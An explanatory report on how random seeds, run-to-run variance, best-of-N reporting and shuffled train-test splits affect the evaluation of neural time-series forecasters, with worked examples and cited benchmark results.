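# Random shuffling, train-test splits and run-to-run variance in neural time-series forecasting

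## How a neural forecaster is trained and scored, and where chance enters

A time series is a record of one quantity at successive times, such as hourly electricity demand or daily sales. Forecasting means estimating later values from earlier ones. Statisticians have long done this with models such as ARIMA, which roughly predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and its own recent forecast errors. Many researchers now use neural networks instead. A neural network consists of layers of simple calculations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program tunes until the network's output fits past data.

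Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* that most traditional statistical methods give the same answer every time they are fitted to the same data. Training a neural network involves random choices, so training twice on the same series generally produces two networks with different errors. Moving the boundary between training and test data also changes the error.

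### Windows, horizons and the split

Suppose a shop sells these numbers of umbrellas on ten successive days:

12, 14, 13, 16, 18, 17, 20, 22, 21, 24

A network needs many training examples, but a time series is a single sequence, so the programmer cuts it into windows. Each window pairs a run of past values, used as input, with the values that follow, used as targets. The horizon is how many steps ahead the forecast reaches. With three input values and a horizon of two days, ten daily values give six windows, each starting one day after the previous one.

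| Window | Inputs | Targets | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 14, 13 | 16, 18 | training |
| 2 | 14, 13, 16 | 18, 17 | training |
| 3 | 13, 16, 18 | 17, 20 | left out |
| 4 | 16, 18, 17 | 20, 22 | test |
| 5 | 18, 17, 20 | 22, 21 | test |
| 6 | 17, 20, 22 | 21, 24 | test |

The last column follows a chronological split, with the first six days for training and the last four for testing. Every value the network trains on comes before every value it must forecast in testing. Window 3 has one target on each side of the boundary, so it is excluded. The inputs of window 4 come from the training days, which is fair because anyone forecasting on the evening of day six would know them.

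Real studies do the same on a larger scale. Chandra, Goyal and Gupta (2021), in *Evaluation of deep learning models for multi-step ahead time series prediction*, used five inputs and a horizon of ten, and trained on the first 60 percent of up to 1,000 values. Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, cut hourly market prices into 30,000 windows per asset, with 24 hours of input for a 4-hour horizon and 96 hours for a 24-hour horizon. Saidd then split the windows in time order, with the first 70 percent for training, the next 15 percent for validation (choosing settings) and the last 15 percent for testing.

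Both studies use the direct strategy, in which the network outputs all steps of the horizon at once. The alternative is the recursive strategy, in which the network predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as input for the next, so errors in early steps carry into later ones.

### The score

The usual measure of error is the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² )

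Here yᵢ is an observed value, ŷᵢ the forecast for it and N the number of forecasts. The result is in the units of the series, and lower is better. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

An RMSE means little without a baseline to compare it with. The simplest baseline is the persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value for every step of the horizon. For window 4, it predicts 17 for both steps, while the true values are 20 and 22, so the errors are 3 and 5. The errors are 2 and 1 for window 5, and −1 and 2 for window 6. The squares add up to 44, their mean is 7.33, and the RMSE is 2.71 umbrellas. A network with an RMSE of 3 on these four days would be less accurate than the persistence forecast.

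The RMSE also depends on the forecast horizon. In this example it is 2.16 for the one-day-ahead forecasts and 3.16 for the two-day-ahead forecasts, and a single figure in a paper is usually an average across horizons. Some papers instead report the mean absolute error (2.33 in this example), which gives large misses less weight. Many also rescale the data first. Chandra and colleagues scaled each series to the range from 0 to 1, so an RMSE of 0.02 in their tables is 2 percent of that range.

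### Training and the families of models

Training starts from random weights. The program takes a small group of training windows, called a batch, computes the network's forecasts for it, and measures the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error and moves on to the next batch. One pass through all the training windows is an epoch, and training may take hundreds of epochs. The final network is then scored on the test windows. A run is one complete cycle of training and scoring.

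The families differ in what happens between input and forecast. A simple recurrent network processes a window one value at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, from step to step:

hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the new value, hₜ₋₁ the state from the step before, W, U and b are weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A final layer turns the state into forecasts. During training the error signal has to pass back through every step, and on the way it tends to fade to nothing or to explode, so these networks have trouble linking values that lie far apart.

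The long short-term memory network (LSTM) was the remedy for this problem. It adds a second store, the cell, and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. One gate sets how much of the cell's old content stays, another how much new content enters, and the third how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. A bidirectional LSTM runs one LSTM over the window from first value to last and another from last to first, then joins their outputs. Both read only the input window, so the reversed LSTM uses no future values. An encoder-decoder LSTM uses one LSTM to condense the inputs and another to produce the forecasts. The encoder's final state becomes the decoder's initial state, as Zhu and Chollet describe in *Working with RNNs*, a guide to the Keras software library.

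A one-dimensional convolutional network slides small filters along the window and keeps no state. A filter of width three multiplies three neighboring values by three weights, adds the products and moves on a step, so it responds to a shape such as a spike wherever it occurs in the window. Chandra and colleagues tested a version with 64 filters of width three, followed by a pooling layer that keeps the larger of two neighboring outputs. Recent comparisons also include Transformers, which weigh parts of the input against one another directly, and linear models, which compute each forecast as little more than a weighted sum of the inputs.

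One meaning of "ensemble" in this literature is a set of neural networks whose forecasts are averaged. If the networks differ only in the seed, the set is a seed ensemble. Averaging helps because the members make partly different mistakes. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that combining just two such image classifiers raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points.

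The word also covers methods that use decision trees without neural networks. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the training windows and a random choice of input columns, then averages the trees. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, training each to correct the errors left by the earlier trees. Random sampling is optional in gradient boosting, and Raste and colleagues note that without it every seed gives the same result.

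### Where chance enters

In the order in which a study proceeds, chance can enter at six points.

1. The split. A random split assigns windows to training or test by lot, and the same can happen with a validation set. A chronological split involves no draw, although somebody still chose the date of the boundary.
2. The hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings that training itself does not tune, such as the number of units in a layer. Raste and colleagues tried 500 random combinations for each model; another 500 might have put a different one on top.
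3. The starting weights. The program draws them from a distribution, often a bell curve around zero.
4. The batch order. Most programs reshuffle the training windows before every epoch.
5. Dropout. During training the program sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero, which keeps the network from depending too heavily on any one of them.
6. The hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs) can carry out the same calculation in a different order on each occasion.

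A seed can fix the first five. Computers generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Raste and colleagues use a "data seed" for the split and a separate "model seed" for training, so that they can vary one while holding the other fixed. As a check, they fixed both and repeated the work 50 times on ordinary processors, and the results did not vary.

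Whether a given seed fixes all five depends on the code, and "three seeds" can refer to different experiments in different papers. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but not the data shuffling. All three runs in each group therefore went through the data in the same order, and the published spread leaves out variation from data order. Saidd deliberately used one fixed seed for the hyperparameter search and three others for the final training, so the spread across those three runs leaves out variation from the search.

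Setting a random seed does not control variation from hardware. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums into parts and, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains, the total depends on the order in which it combines them. Software may also time several algorithms for an operation and use the fastest, which can change between runs. *TinyCast* (2026), a forecasting paper, gives both reasons why a rerun with the same seed may differ in the last bits.

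Training can magnify differences in the last bits of a number. Summers and Dinneen trained an image classifier twice, changing only one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three epochs, one network was right on 41.3 percent of the test images and the other on 30.9 percent. By the end both had reached about 90 percent, but they were still distinct networks with slightly different scores. Linear models did not diverge in this way. In *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), two runs of an investment model with the same seed on the same device returned 183 and 281 percent. That case is extreme because the model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which its own actions change the data for the next update, whereas a forecaster's training windows stay the same.

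Researchers can remove hardware chance, but the code runs more slowly, by about 15 percent in Summers and Dinneen's test. PyTorch, one of the main neural-network libraries, has a switch that forces deterministic algorithms and stops with an error where none exists, according to its *Reproducibility* notes. The notes do not guarantee identical results across software releases, or between a GPU and an ordinary processor. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) used this switch, turned off the automatic choice of algorithm, seeded every random-number generator involved, and confirmed on each machine that one epoch gave the same result. They then trained each forecaster with 100 seeds, so the spread they report is only seed variance.

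### Three operations under one name

Papers use "shuffling" for three different things. The rarest is scrambling the time steps inside an input to test whether a model uses their order. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, applied this test to forecasters built around large language models. They shuffled the whole input, shuffled only its older half, or swapped the two halves. On hourly data from electricity transformers, a full shuffle raised the error of one such forecaster, Time-LLM, by 52 percent, so order mattered. But it raised the error by 56 percent in a version with the language model removed, which is evidence that the sensitivity to order did not come from the language model. Shuffling only the older half raised the error of both versions by only about 5 percent.

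Shuffling the windows before the split also determines which windows form the test set. If windows 4 and 6 of the umbrella series land in the training set and window 5 in the test set, both targets of window 5 (22 and 21) also appear in the training data. This is a form of leakage, meaning that the training data contains information a real forecaster would not have.

Batch shuffling changes only the order in which the training windows reach the network and does not affect the test set. This is harmless for a network that treats each window separately, because the forecast for a window depends on the inputs in that window and the current weights, and the values inside the window keep their order. The total training error is a sum over windows, so it is the same in any order. The order does affect the sequence of weight adjustments, and so the exact network at the end of training. Shuffling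 is also useful because neighboring windows are near copies (windows 4 and 5 share four of their five values), and a batch made of neighbors would pull the weights toward one short stretch of the series.

An ordinary LSTM counts as such a network, despite its memory. Zhu and Chollet explain that a recurrent layer normally resets its state with each new batch, on the assumption that every sample is independent of the past. The state therefore carries information between the values within a window, but not from one window to the next.

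The exception is a "stateful" network, which carries its state from one batch to the next. It suits very long sequences. Zhu and Chollet give the example of about 1,500 steps cut into 16 consecutive pieces, where the network starts each piece with the state left by the previous one. If the pieces were shuffled, the network might start the third piece with the state left by the twelfth, and it would train on a sequence that never occurred. The Keras reference documentation therefore requires users of stateful layers to turn shuffling off.

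## Why papers average many runs, and what the average measures

The test error depends on the random seed, so one run gives only one of many possible errors. Researchers repeat the training with different seeds to find out where those errors fall and how much they vary.

Suppose someone trains a small network on the umbrella series five times, changing only the seed, and gets test RMSEs of 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.6 umbrellas. The persistence forecast had an RMSE of 2.71 on the same days. The network's error is lower than that with one seed and higher with the other four, so a researcher who stopped after one run could have published either conclusion about which forecast is better.

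### Mean, standard deviation, standard error and interval

The mean, m, is the sum of the errors divided by the number of runs, n. Here it is 3.0 umbrellas. The standard deviation, s, measures how far a typical run lies from the mean:

s = √( Σ (eᵢ − m)² / (n − 1) )

where eᵢ is the error of run i. In the example s is 0.41. It describes the runs themselves, so training more networks does not make it smaller. More runs only make the estimate of it more precise.

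The standard error is s/√n, or 0.18 in the example. It measures how far the mean of n runs typically lies from the mean that an unlimited number of runs would give. Unlike the standard deviation, it shrinks as runs accumulate, but halving it takes four times as many runs.

A 95 percent confidence interval turns the standard error into a range for that long-run mean:

m ± t · s/√n

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when there are few runs, because s is then a rough estimate. For five runs, t is 2.78 and the interval goes from 2.5 to 3.5 umbrellas. Persistence, at 2.71, lies inside it, so five runs are too few to tell whether this network is better or worse than persistence on average. "95 percent" means that if many people each trained n networks and calculated an interval this way, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the long-run mean.

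With 30 runs, t is 2.05, so the confidence interval extends 2.05/√30, or about 0.37, standard deviations to either side of the mean. If the errors are normally distributed, the error of a 31st run has a 95 percent chance of falling within about 2.08 standard deviations of the mean, a range more than five times as wide. Comparing two training procedures requires the narrow range, but someone who will train the network once and then use it needs the wide one.

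"±" can stand for the standard deviation, the standard error or the half-width of a confidence interval. If 54.06 ± 0.56 gives the standard deviation of 30 runs, the standard error is 0.10 and the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is 0.21. A reader who mistakes one for another can misjudge the spread by a factor of up to about five.

### What the interval covers

An interval calculated from runs with different seeds describes the mean error of one training procedure on one test set. All the runs forecast the same test values, so if the test month happened to be calm, all 30 errors come out low together, and the interval is just as narrow as it would be for a typical month. The interval doesn't measure how the error would differ on other test periods or other series.

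*SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the activity of groups of neurons, shows how much uncertainty an interval based on seeds alone can leave out. It scores each model on 39 recording sessions, and for three of its seven model types it also has runs with two or three seeds. The spread across seeds was about a hundred times smaller than the standard error across sessions. The gap between the leading models and the classical ones was large compared with both. The leading models kept the same order when the seed changed, so seeds alone would have made that order look settled. But their scores differed by about the standard error across sessions, so the paper treats the order as only suggestive.

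The interval describes the uncertainty in the mean RMSE, not in a single forecast. If the mean RMSE is 54 with an interval of ±0.2, the researcher knows the mean precisely, but individual forecasts are still typically off by about 54 units.

### Best-of-N reporting

Some papers train N networks and publish only the lowest test error. This error lies below the mean, and the gap tends to grow with N. For normally distributed errors, the expected gap is known.

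| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval around the mean | Expected distance of the lowest error below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 s | 0.85 s |
| 5 | 1.24 s | 1.16 s |
| 10 | 0.72 s | 1.54 s |
| 30 | 0.37 s | 2.04 s |
| 100 | 0.20 s | 2.51 s |

With more runs, the mean error gets closer to a fixed value, while the minimum keeps falling. A best-of-N figure therefore depends partly on how many runs the researcher did. It also favors unstable models, because the best run falls below the mean by an amount proportional to the standard deviation. Of two models with the same mean error, the one with twice the standard deviation has a best run twice as far below the mean, so it looks better.

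Picking the best run is legitimate if the researcher chooses it by validation error, since the test set then plays no part in the choice. If the researcher chooses it by test error, some of its advantage over the other runs is luck on those particular test values, and the advantage will probably shrink on a new test period.

*Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) introduces a forecaster called EntroPE and now reports its main results as means over three seeds. Its appendix reproduces an earlier comparison that used EntroPE's best seed and took many competitors' figures from another publication. On ETTh1, a standard benchmark of hourly data from an electricity transformer, the best-seed mean squared error (MSE, the square of the RMSE) was 0.417. The newer mean is 0.427, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

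Best-seed selection probably explains only part of this difference. The gap is 2.5 standard deviations, but picking the best of three normally distributed results would gain only 0.85 standard deviations on average. On ETTm2, a related dataset, the best-seed figure was 0.286 and the newer mean is 0.285, whereas selection should make the best-seed figure lower than the mean. The model's settings probably also changed between the two comparisons.

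### Thirty runs per network on the S&P 500

*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) is the most detailed recent treatment of the problem. Sitaula and Opitz forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' share prices, using data from January 2006 to July 2025. Each input covered five days and nine variables, including the closing level, a volatility index, interest rates and unemployment. They split the data chronologically, using the first 80 percent of the days, up to about September 2021, for training and holding back the last tenth of that period for validation. They tested on the remaining 966 days.

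They tried 24 network configurations: six LSTMs with one layer, six with two or three layers, and the same numbers of simple recurrent networks. For each configuration, they chose the training settings using the validation data and then trained 30 networks, 720 in all. They compared every mean with the persistence forecast. Chandra and colleagues also used 30 runs per model.

The table gives the main results in index points. The last two columns are calculated from the published means and standard deviations and do not appear in the paper.

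| Forecaster | Mean RMSE ± standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean (calculated) | Expected best of 30 if normal (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | – | – |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | – | – |
| Best single-layer LSTM (30 units) | 54.06 ± 0.56 | 53.85 to 54.27 | 52.92 |
| Best multi-layer LSTM | 54.41 ± 0.50 | 54.22 to 54.60 | 53.39 |
| Best simple recurrent network (three layers) | 53.97 ± 0.31 | 53.85 to 54.09 | 53.34 |
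| Single-layer recurrent network, 50 units | 56.27 ± 0.83 | 55.96 to 56.58 | 54.57 |
| Single-layer recurrent network, 150 units | 58.79 ± 7.06 | 56.15 to 61.43 | 44.37 |

No configuration had a mean RMSE below that of persistence. The three-layer recurrent network came closest, with a mean 0.81 points higher. The results table gives its mean as 53.97, but one passage in the paper's text gives 54.62 ± 0.64. This report uses the table's figure because it matches both the paper's comparison of model families and the average of ten further networks of this type.

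Some individual runs beat persistence. The lowest RMSE among the 180 single-layer recurrent networks was 52.99. Sitaula and Opitz do not count that run as evidence of forecasting skill, because it was the best of the 180 and every configuration's mean RMSE was above 56.

They also built two ensembles, each of ten networks trained with different random seeds. Averaging the forecasts of ten LSTMs gave an RMSE of 53.90, compared with an average of 54.06 for the individual networks. For ten three-layer recurrent networks, the figures were 53.71 and 53.97. Both ensembles still had a higher RMSE than the persistence forecast.

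The gain from averaging also shows how much the members disagreed, because an ensemble's MSE equals the average MSE of its members minus the average squared distance between their forecasts and the ensemble's forecast. For the recurrent networks, this gives a typical distance of about 5 index points. The ten runs had nearly equal RMSEs, between 53.24 and 54.41, but their forecasts differed by several points on an ordinary day.

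Sitaula and Opitz then compared each ensemble with persistence using the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether a difference in accuracy is larger than day-to-day variation would produce by chance. The p-values were 0.18 for the LSTMs and 0.25 for the recurrent networks, so neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

This is consistent with the intervals in the table, which lie entirely above 53.16, because the intervals cover only variation between seeds on a fixed set of 966 test days, while the test treats those days as a sample from a longer history. The published figures for the recurrent ensemble imply a standard error of about 0.5 index points from the choice of days, compared with 0.06 for the mean of 30 runs from the choice of seeds. The average recurrent network therefore almost certainly did worse than persistence on these days, but it is uncertain whether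 an ensemble of them would do worse over another four years. Sitaula and Opitz attribute the result to a test set too short to show a difference, and do not conclude that the ensembles match persistence.

### What best-of-30 would have done to these results

By their means, the recurrent network (53.97) is slightly ahead of the LSTM (54.06), and both trail persistence (53.16). Under normality, publishing the best of 30 runs would be expected to give:

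- LSTM: 54.06 − 2.04 × 0.56 = 52.92
- Recurrent network: 53.97 − 2.04 × 0.31 = 53.34

The LSTM would lead and would appear to beat persistence. The recurrent network would fall behind because its runs are more consistent. The paper does not report this calculation.

The two means in this example are so close that 30 runs hardly separate them, but the same reversal can happen when the gap is clearer. Among the single-layer recurrent networks, the one with 50 units averaged 56.27 ± 0.83 and the one with 100 units averaged 57.18 ± 1.66. The gap of 0.91 points is 2.7 times its standard error. The expected best of 30 runs is 54.57 for the 50-unit network and 53.79 for the 100-unit network, which puts the network with the worse average ahead.

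The formula assumes that errors are roughly normal, which we can check on a small scale with the ten recurrent networks in the ensemble. Their errors had a mean of 53.97 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so the expected minimum is 53.40. The actual minimum was 53.24, which is well within the variation expected from ten draws.

The formula fails for the unstable network with 150 units. It predicts a best run of about 44, but none of the 180 single-layer recurrent runs got below 52.99. The errors must be lopsided, with a few very bad runs and no correspondingly good ones. For example, one failed run with an RMSE of about 96 and 29 runs at about 57.5 would produce the published mean and standard deviation. Best-of-N reporting would hide such a failure. The mean alone would also mislead, since it would be 1.3 points higher than the RMSE of a typical run. This is a good reason to publish the standard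 deviation or a plot of all the runs.

Sitaula and Opitz estimate that reporting the best of 10 to 30 runs lowers a published RMSE by 1 to 3 points on this task, which agrees with the formula for most of their configurations. They warn that tuning makes the effect larger. Their search covered 27 combinations of settings per configuration. If a researcher trained each combination 30 times and published the lowest of the 810 test errors, the published error would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, even if all the combinations were equally good.

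They criticize two other practices in stock forecasting: leaving out the persistence baseline, and smoothing the test prices before measuring the error. They say these practices, combined with best-of-N reporting, can turn an RMSE of about 55 into a published figure of about 34. Most of that reduction would come from the smoothing, which they estimate lowers the RMSE by 10 to 20 points. However, all their results tables use actual prices, so the paper does not measure this effect directly. Best-of-N reporting distorts the error less, but here it would be enough to bring a network's error below the baseline's.

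### How papers report their runs

Current practice varies widely. The following papers are examples, and they do not show how common each habit is.

Tan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *GatedLinear*, average every result over three seeds but publish no measure of spread. They answered "No" to the question about error bars on the checklist for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and gave lack of space as the reason. Their model's average MSE is only 0.001 lower than the next best model's on ETTm2 (0.196 against 0.197) and on the Weather benchmark (0.173 against 0.174). In the EntroPE paper, the standard deviation across three seeds was between 0.001 and 0.005 for EntroPE's own averages on seven datasets. The models differ, so this is only a rough guide, but a margin of 0.001 could easily come from the choice of seeds.

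*TVGL-CFM* (2026), a paper on generating and forecasting networks of brain activity, also gives three-seed means in its main tables "for legibility" and puts the standard deviations in an appendix. On one measure of how closely generated data resemble real recordings, the standard deviation is as much as 9 percent of the mean.

*MSAR* (2026) proposes an addition to existing forecasters and compares each forecaster with and without it. The paper reports no error bars, intervals or significance tests. It acknowledges that its improvements are point estimates and that it did not systematically study variation across seeds. It also notes that an average over several horizons gives no information about seed variance.

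Even when a paper publishes a standard deviation, an estimate from three runs is very imprecise. If the results are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation goes from about half to six times the estimate. With 30 runs, it goes from about 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate.

### The case for single runs

The main argument for training only once is that thirty runs take thirty times as much compute, and a large model may take days to train. Researchers with a fixed compute budget may reasonably prefer testing once on each of ten datasets to testing ten times on one, especially if the results vary more between datasets than between seeds.

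The argument is weaker when a study has already run a large search. In one experiment, *MSAR* tunes the models over a grid of 180 combinations of settings. Training the best combination with two more seeds would add about 1 percent to the compute needed to search a grid of that size.

*TinyCast* trains its final model with three seeds, which takes less compute than repeating every comparison. The main error score varied by 0.0009 from lowest to highest. Nearly all the paper's other comparisons use single runs with one seed, which readers can judge against that range. This is much better than having no measure of spread, but the range is too lenient as a threshold. Three draws from a normal distribution span about 1.7 standard deviations on average, so the standard deviation here is roughly 0.0005. Because chance affects both runs in a comparison, the difference between them has to reach about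 2.8 standard deviations, or 0.0015, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The method also assumes that every variant of the model is as stable as the final one.

The other argument is that the spread is small on large datasets, and several papers partly support it. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) measured the standard deviation over ten seeds in 168 settings and describes it as small compared with the average improvements it reports. Most of the values are a few thousandths in MSE, although some exceed 0.012. Comparing them with the average improvement supports the overall claim, but does not show that each individual improvement is larger than the noise.

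*Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics* (2026) retrained its model with five seeds on seven datasets. The standard deviation across seeds was usually below 0.011, but it reached 0.027, or 6.5 percent of the mean, on a dataset of fine-particle air pollution. Within the Weather dataset, it rose from 0.001 at a horizon of 192 steps to 0.010, or 4 percent of the mean, at 336 steps.

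The EntroPE results show that a large training set does not guarantee a small spread between runs. With five seeds and fixed settings, the standard deviation on Weather was at most 0.001 at every horizon. ETTm2 has nearly as many training windows (about 34,500, compared with 36,800), but its standard deviation at the longest horizon was 0.010, close to the 0.012 on ETTh2, which has only a quarter as many windows. The spread also depends on the model. On Weather at 336 steps, the hyperbolic model's spread was about ten times EntroPE's.

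Even when the spread between runs is small, a single run of each model can also give the wrong ranking if the differences between models are equally small. In the S&P 500 study, the LSTM with 30 units had an average error of 54.06 ± 0.56, and the one with 10 units had 54.48 ± 0.51. These standard deviations are about 1 percent of the error. If the errors are normally distributed, comparing one run of each network would still give the wrong ranking about 29 percent of the time. Comparing averages over 30 runs of each reduces that chance to about 0.1 percent.

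Whether one run is enough therefore depends on the size of the difference relative to the spread. *MSAR* reports that adding its method to DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, lowers average MSE on exchange rates from 0.524 to 0.372. Seed variance could plausibly explain that gap only if the standard deviation were about 0.055, twice the largest value in the five-seed studies above. In the same table, DLinear's average MSE on ETTm1 falls only from 0.354 to 0.353. Single runs could establish a difference that small only if the standard deviation were below 0.0004.

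## How shuffling before the split lets the future into training

The averages in the previous section describe a network's error on one fixed test set. They are useful only if that test set is as hard to forecast as the real future. When a researcher cuts an ordered series into windows, shuffles them and then draws the test set at random, the test set becomes easier to forecast. The training windows contain copies of the test values, they surround the test values in time, and some come from later periods that a real forecaster could not have seen.

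### Copied values

As the umbrella example showed, the targets of a test window can already be in the training data. If a random draw puts only window 4 in the test set, its two targets appear in five places in the other windows:

| Value to forecast | Where it also appears in training |
|---|---|
| 20 (day 7) | second target of window 3, third input of window 5, second input of window 6 |
| 22 (day 8) | first target of window 5, third input of window 6 |

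The cause is that consecutive windows overlap. When windows of length L are cut every s steps, each shares (L − s)/L of its values with the next, which is four out of five here. Saidd's longer windows, with 96 hours of input and 24 of output, would share 119 of 120 values if cut every hour.

A random split nearly always puts some of these near copies in the training set. Away from the ends of the series, a test window has two immediate neighbors. In an 80/20 split, each neighbor lands in the test set with probability 0.2, so both do with probability 0.2² = 0.04, and at least one is in the training set the other 96 percent of the time. A single value is even less likely to stay out of training. Each umbrella count in the middle of a long series would appear in five windows. If one of those windows is in the test set, the count stays out of training only if the other four are too, which has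 a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

A network can use a test value it saw in training only if it can connect that value to the test window, since it doesn't look up values by date. Nearly identical inputs make this possible. If a training window and a test window share 95 of their 96 input hours, a network flexible enough to fit the training window closely will give almost the same output for the test window. That output will be nearly right, because the windows also share 23 of their 24 target hours, shifted by one position.

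Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, isolated this effect using 3,000 independent random returns, which nobody can forecast. The task was to predict the sum of the next 20 returns from four running averages of past returns. The forecaster found the training example with the most similar inputs and repeated its target. Adjacent targets share 19 of their 20 returns, so an adjacent example's target is a very close guess, even though the inputs contain no information about the future.

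Li measured skill as the correlation between forecast and outcome, which should be zero. With five-fold cross-validation (each fifth of the data serves once as the test set while the rest is used for training), shuffling before the division gave a correlation of 0.318. Dividing the series into five unbroken blocks gave 0.004, with a standard error of 0.012. Both versions train on 80 percent of the data, and about the same amount of it comes from after the test points. But shuffling places this later data next to almost every test point, while unbroken blocks place it next to only those at the block edges.

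The overlap matters for real recordings too. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) studies sensor-data classifiers under random splits. Raising the step between windows from 2 to 20 lowered class-averaged precision by a median of 0.042, and raising it from 2 to 100 lowered it by a median of 0.256. Part of the loss comes from having fewer training windows, so these figures overstate the effect of the overlap. The paper recommends reporting the overlap, (L − s)/L for window length L and step s, beside every score from a random split.

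### Interpolation between known values

Even if the windows don't overlap, a random split leaves most test values with training values on both sides, and estimating a value between two known ones is easier than estimating one beyond the last. If a shopkeeper knows that umbrella sales were 17 on day 6 and 22 on day 8, the midpoint of 19.5 is close to the 20 sold on day 7. On the evening of day 6, the shopkeeper knows only the 17, and a persistence forecast of 17 misses by 3. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that a random split turns forecasting into filling in missing values.

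The advantage is easy to calculate for a random walk, a series in which each step adds an independent change with standard deviation σ. The best forecast h steps ahead has a typical error of σ√h. A forecaster who also knows the value one step after the target can reduce this to σ√(h/(h + 1)). At a horizon of one step, the error falls from σ to 0.71σ. At ten steps it falls from 3.16σ to 0.95σ, so the benefit grows quickly with the horizon.

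These figures are limits because a forecaster under test still receives only past values as input, so later values can influence its output only through the weights. This happens more easily when an input identifies the moment in time. *RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall in Bangladesh, uses records from many weather stations. A random split leaves about 80 percent of the other stations' records for the forecast day in the training set, so a model given the date can learn that day's weather. A random forest with only the station and the calendar as inputs explained 19 percent of the variation in rainfall under a random split and 8 percent under a chronological one. The random-split scores alone would suggest that place and date predict tomorrow's rain better than recent rainfall does.

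Interpolation can also exaggerate a trained model's advantage over a simple one. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) tests the reconstruction of ocean conditions from 400 measured points. Under a random split of the days, every test day was within two days of a training day, and the neural models had about half the temperature error of a nearest-neighbor method. Under a forward split, the nearest training day was 61 to 120 days away, and the nearest-neighbor method had the lower error, 7.40 percent against 8.08 percent. It fits each test day separately, so distant training days don't reduce its accuracy.

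### Later regimes

The level of a series can also change over time. In the first six days the shop never sells more than 18 umbrellas, while every target in the three test windows is 20 or higher. A random forest trained on those six days cannot forecast more than 18, because its output is an average of training targets. Neural networks have no such strict limit, but Hewamalage and colleagues show machine-learning models failing in a similar way on a rising series when the researcher doesn't first convert it to differences. After a random split, the training set contains examples of the higher level, so the test no longer requires the model to forecast above the range it was trained on.

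The same happens with a new tariff, a change in a disease's spread or a stock market crash. A network trained on windows from after the change learns what the new conditions look like. According to Li, the resulting score measures whether a kind of model could have fitted that era, not whether anyone could have used it to forecast at the time.

### Which remedy removes which effect

Researchers have three main remedies, and they differ in how much they remove.

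| Remedy | Copied values | Interpolation | Later regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the series into unbroken blocks, then cut windows inside each block | removed | remains near block edges | remain |
| Also leave a gap between training and test blocks | removed | removed if the gap is longer than the series' memory | remain |
| Chronological split, without training windows that cross the boundary | removed | removed | removed |

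Cutting windows after the split works only if the split keeps stretches of the series intact. In *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) used the same network to classify a machine bearing's state of wear from the same vibration data, but prepared the data in three ways. When they assigned single rows at random and then cut windows, each window mixed unrelated moments, and accuracy was 21.7 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. When they cut overlapping windows first and shuffled those, accuracy was 99.9 percent. When they assigned whole chunks to training or test and cut windows inside them, accuracy was 30 percent.

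The fall from 99.9 to 30 percent is too large to be a typical effect of leakage. Shamim and colleagues defined the stages of wear by position in the recording, so neighboring windows nearly always had the same label. The chunked version also had only 368 training windows before they rebalanced the classes.

A gap is a stretch of data next to the test block that the researcher leaves out of training. Li varied its width in the random-returns experiment by deleting all training examples within g steps of each test point:

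| Gap g | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent skill (true value 0) | 0.340 | 0.134 | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.004 | about 0 |

The effect disappears before the gap reaches 20 steps, the length of the target. Values in real series also depend on earlier values, so Li recommends a gap equal to the horizon plus two to three times the time this dependence takes to fade. When it fades quickly, the gap removes little training data. In the five-fold test, a gap of 20 on each side of the test block removed at most 40 of 2,400 training examples. If the dependence lasted as long as the blocks, the gap would leave almost nothing to train on.

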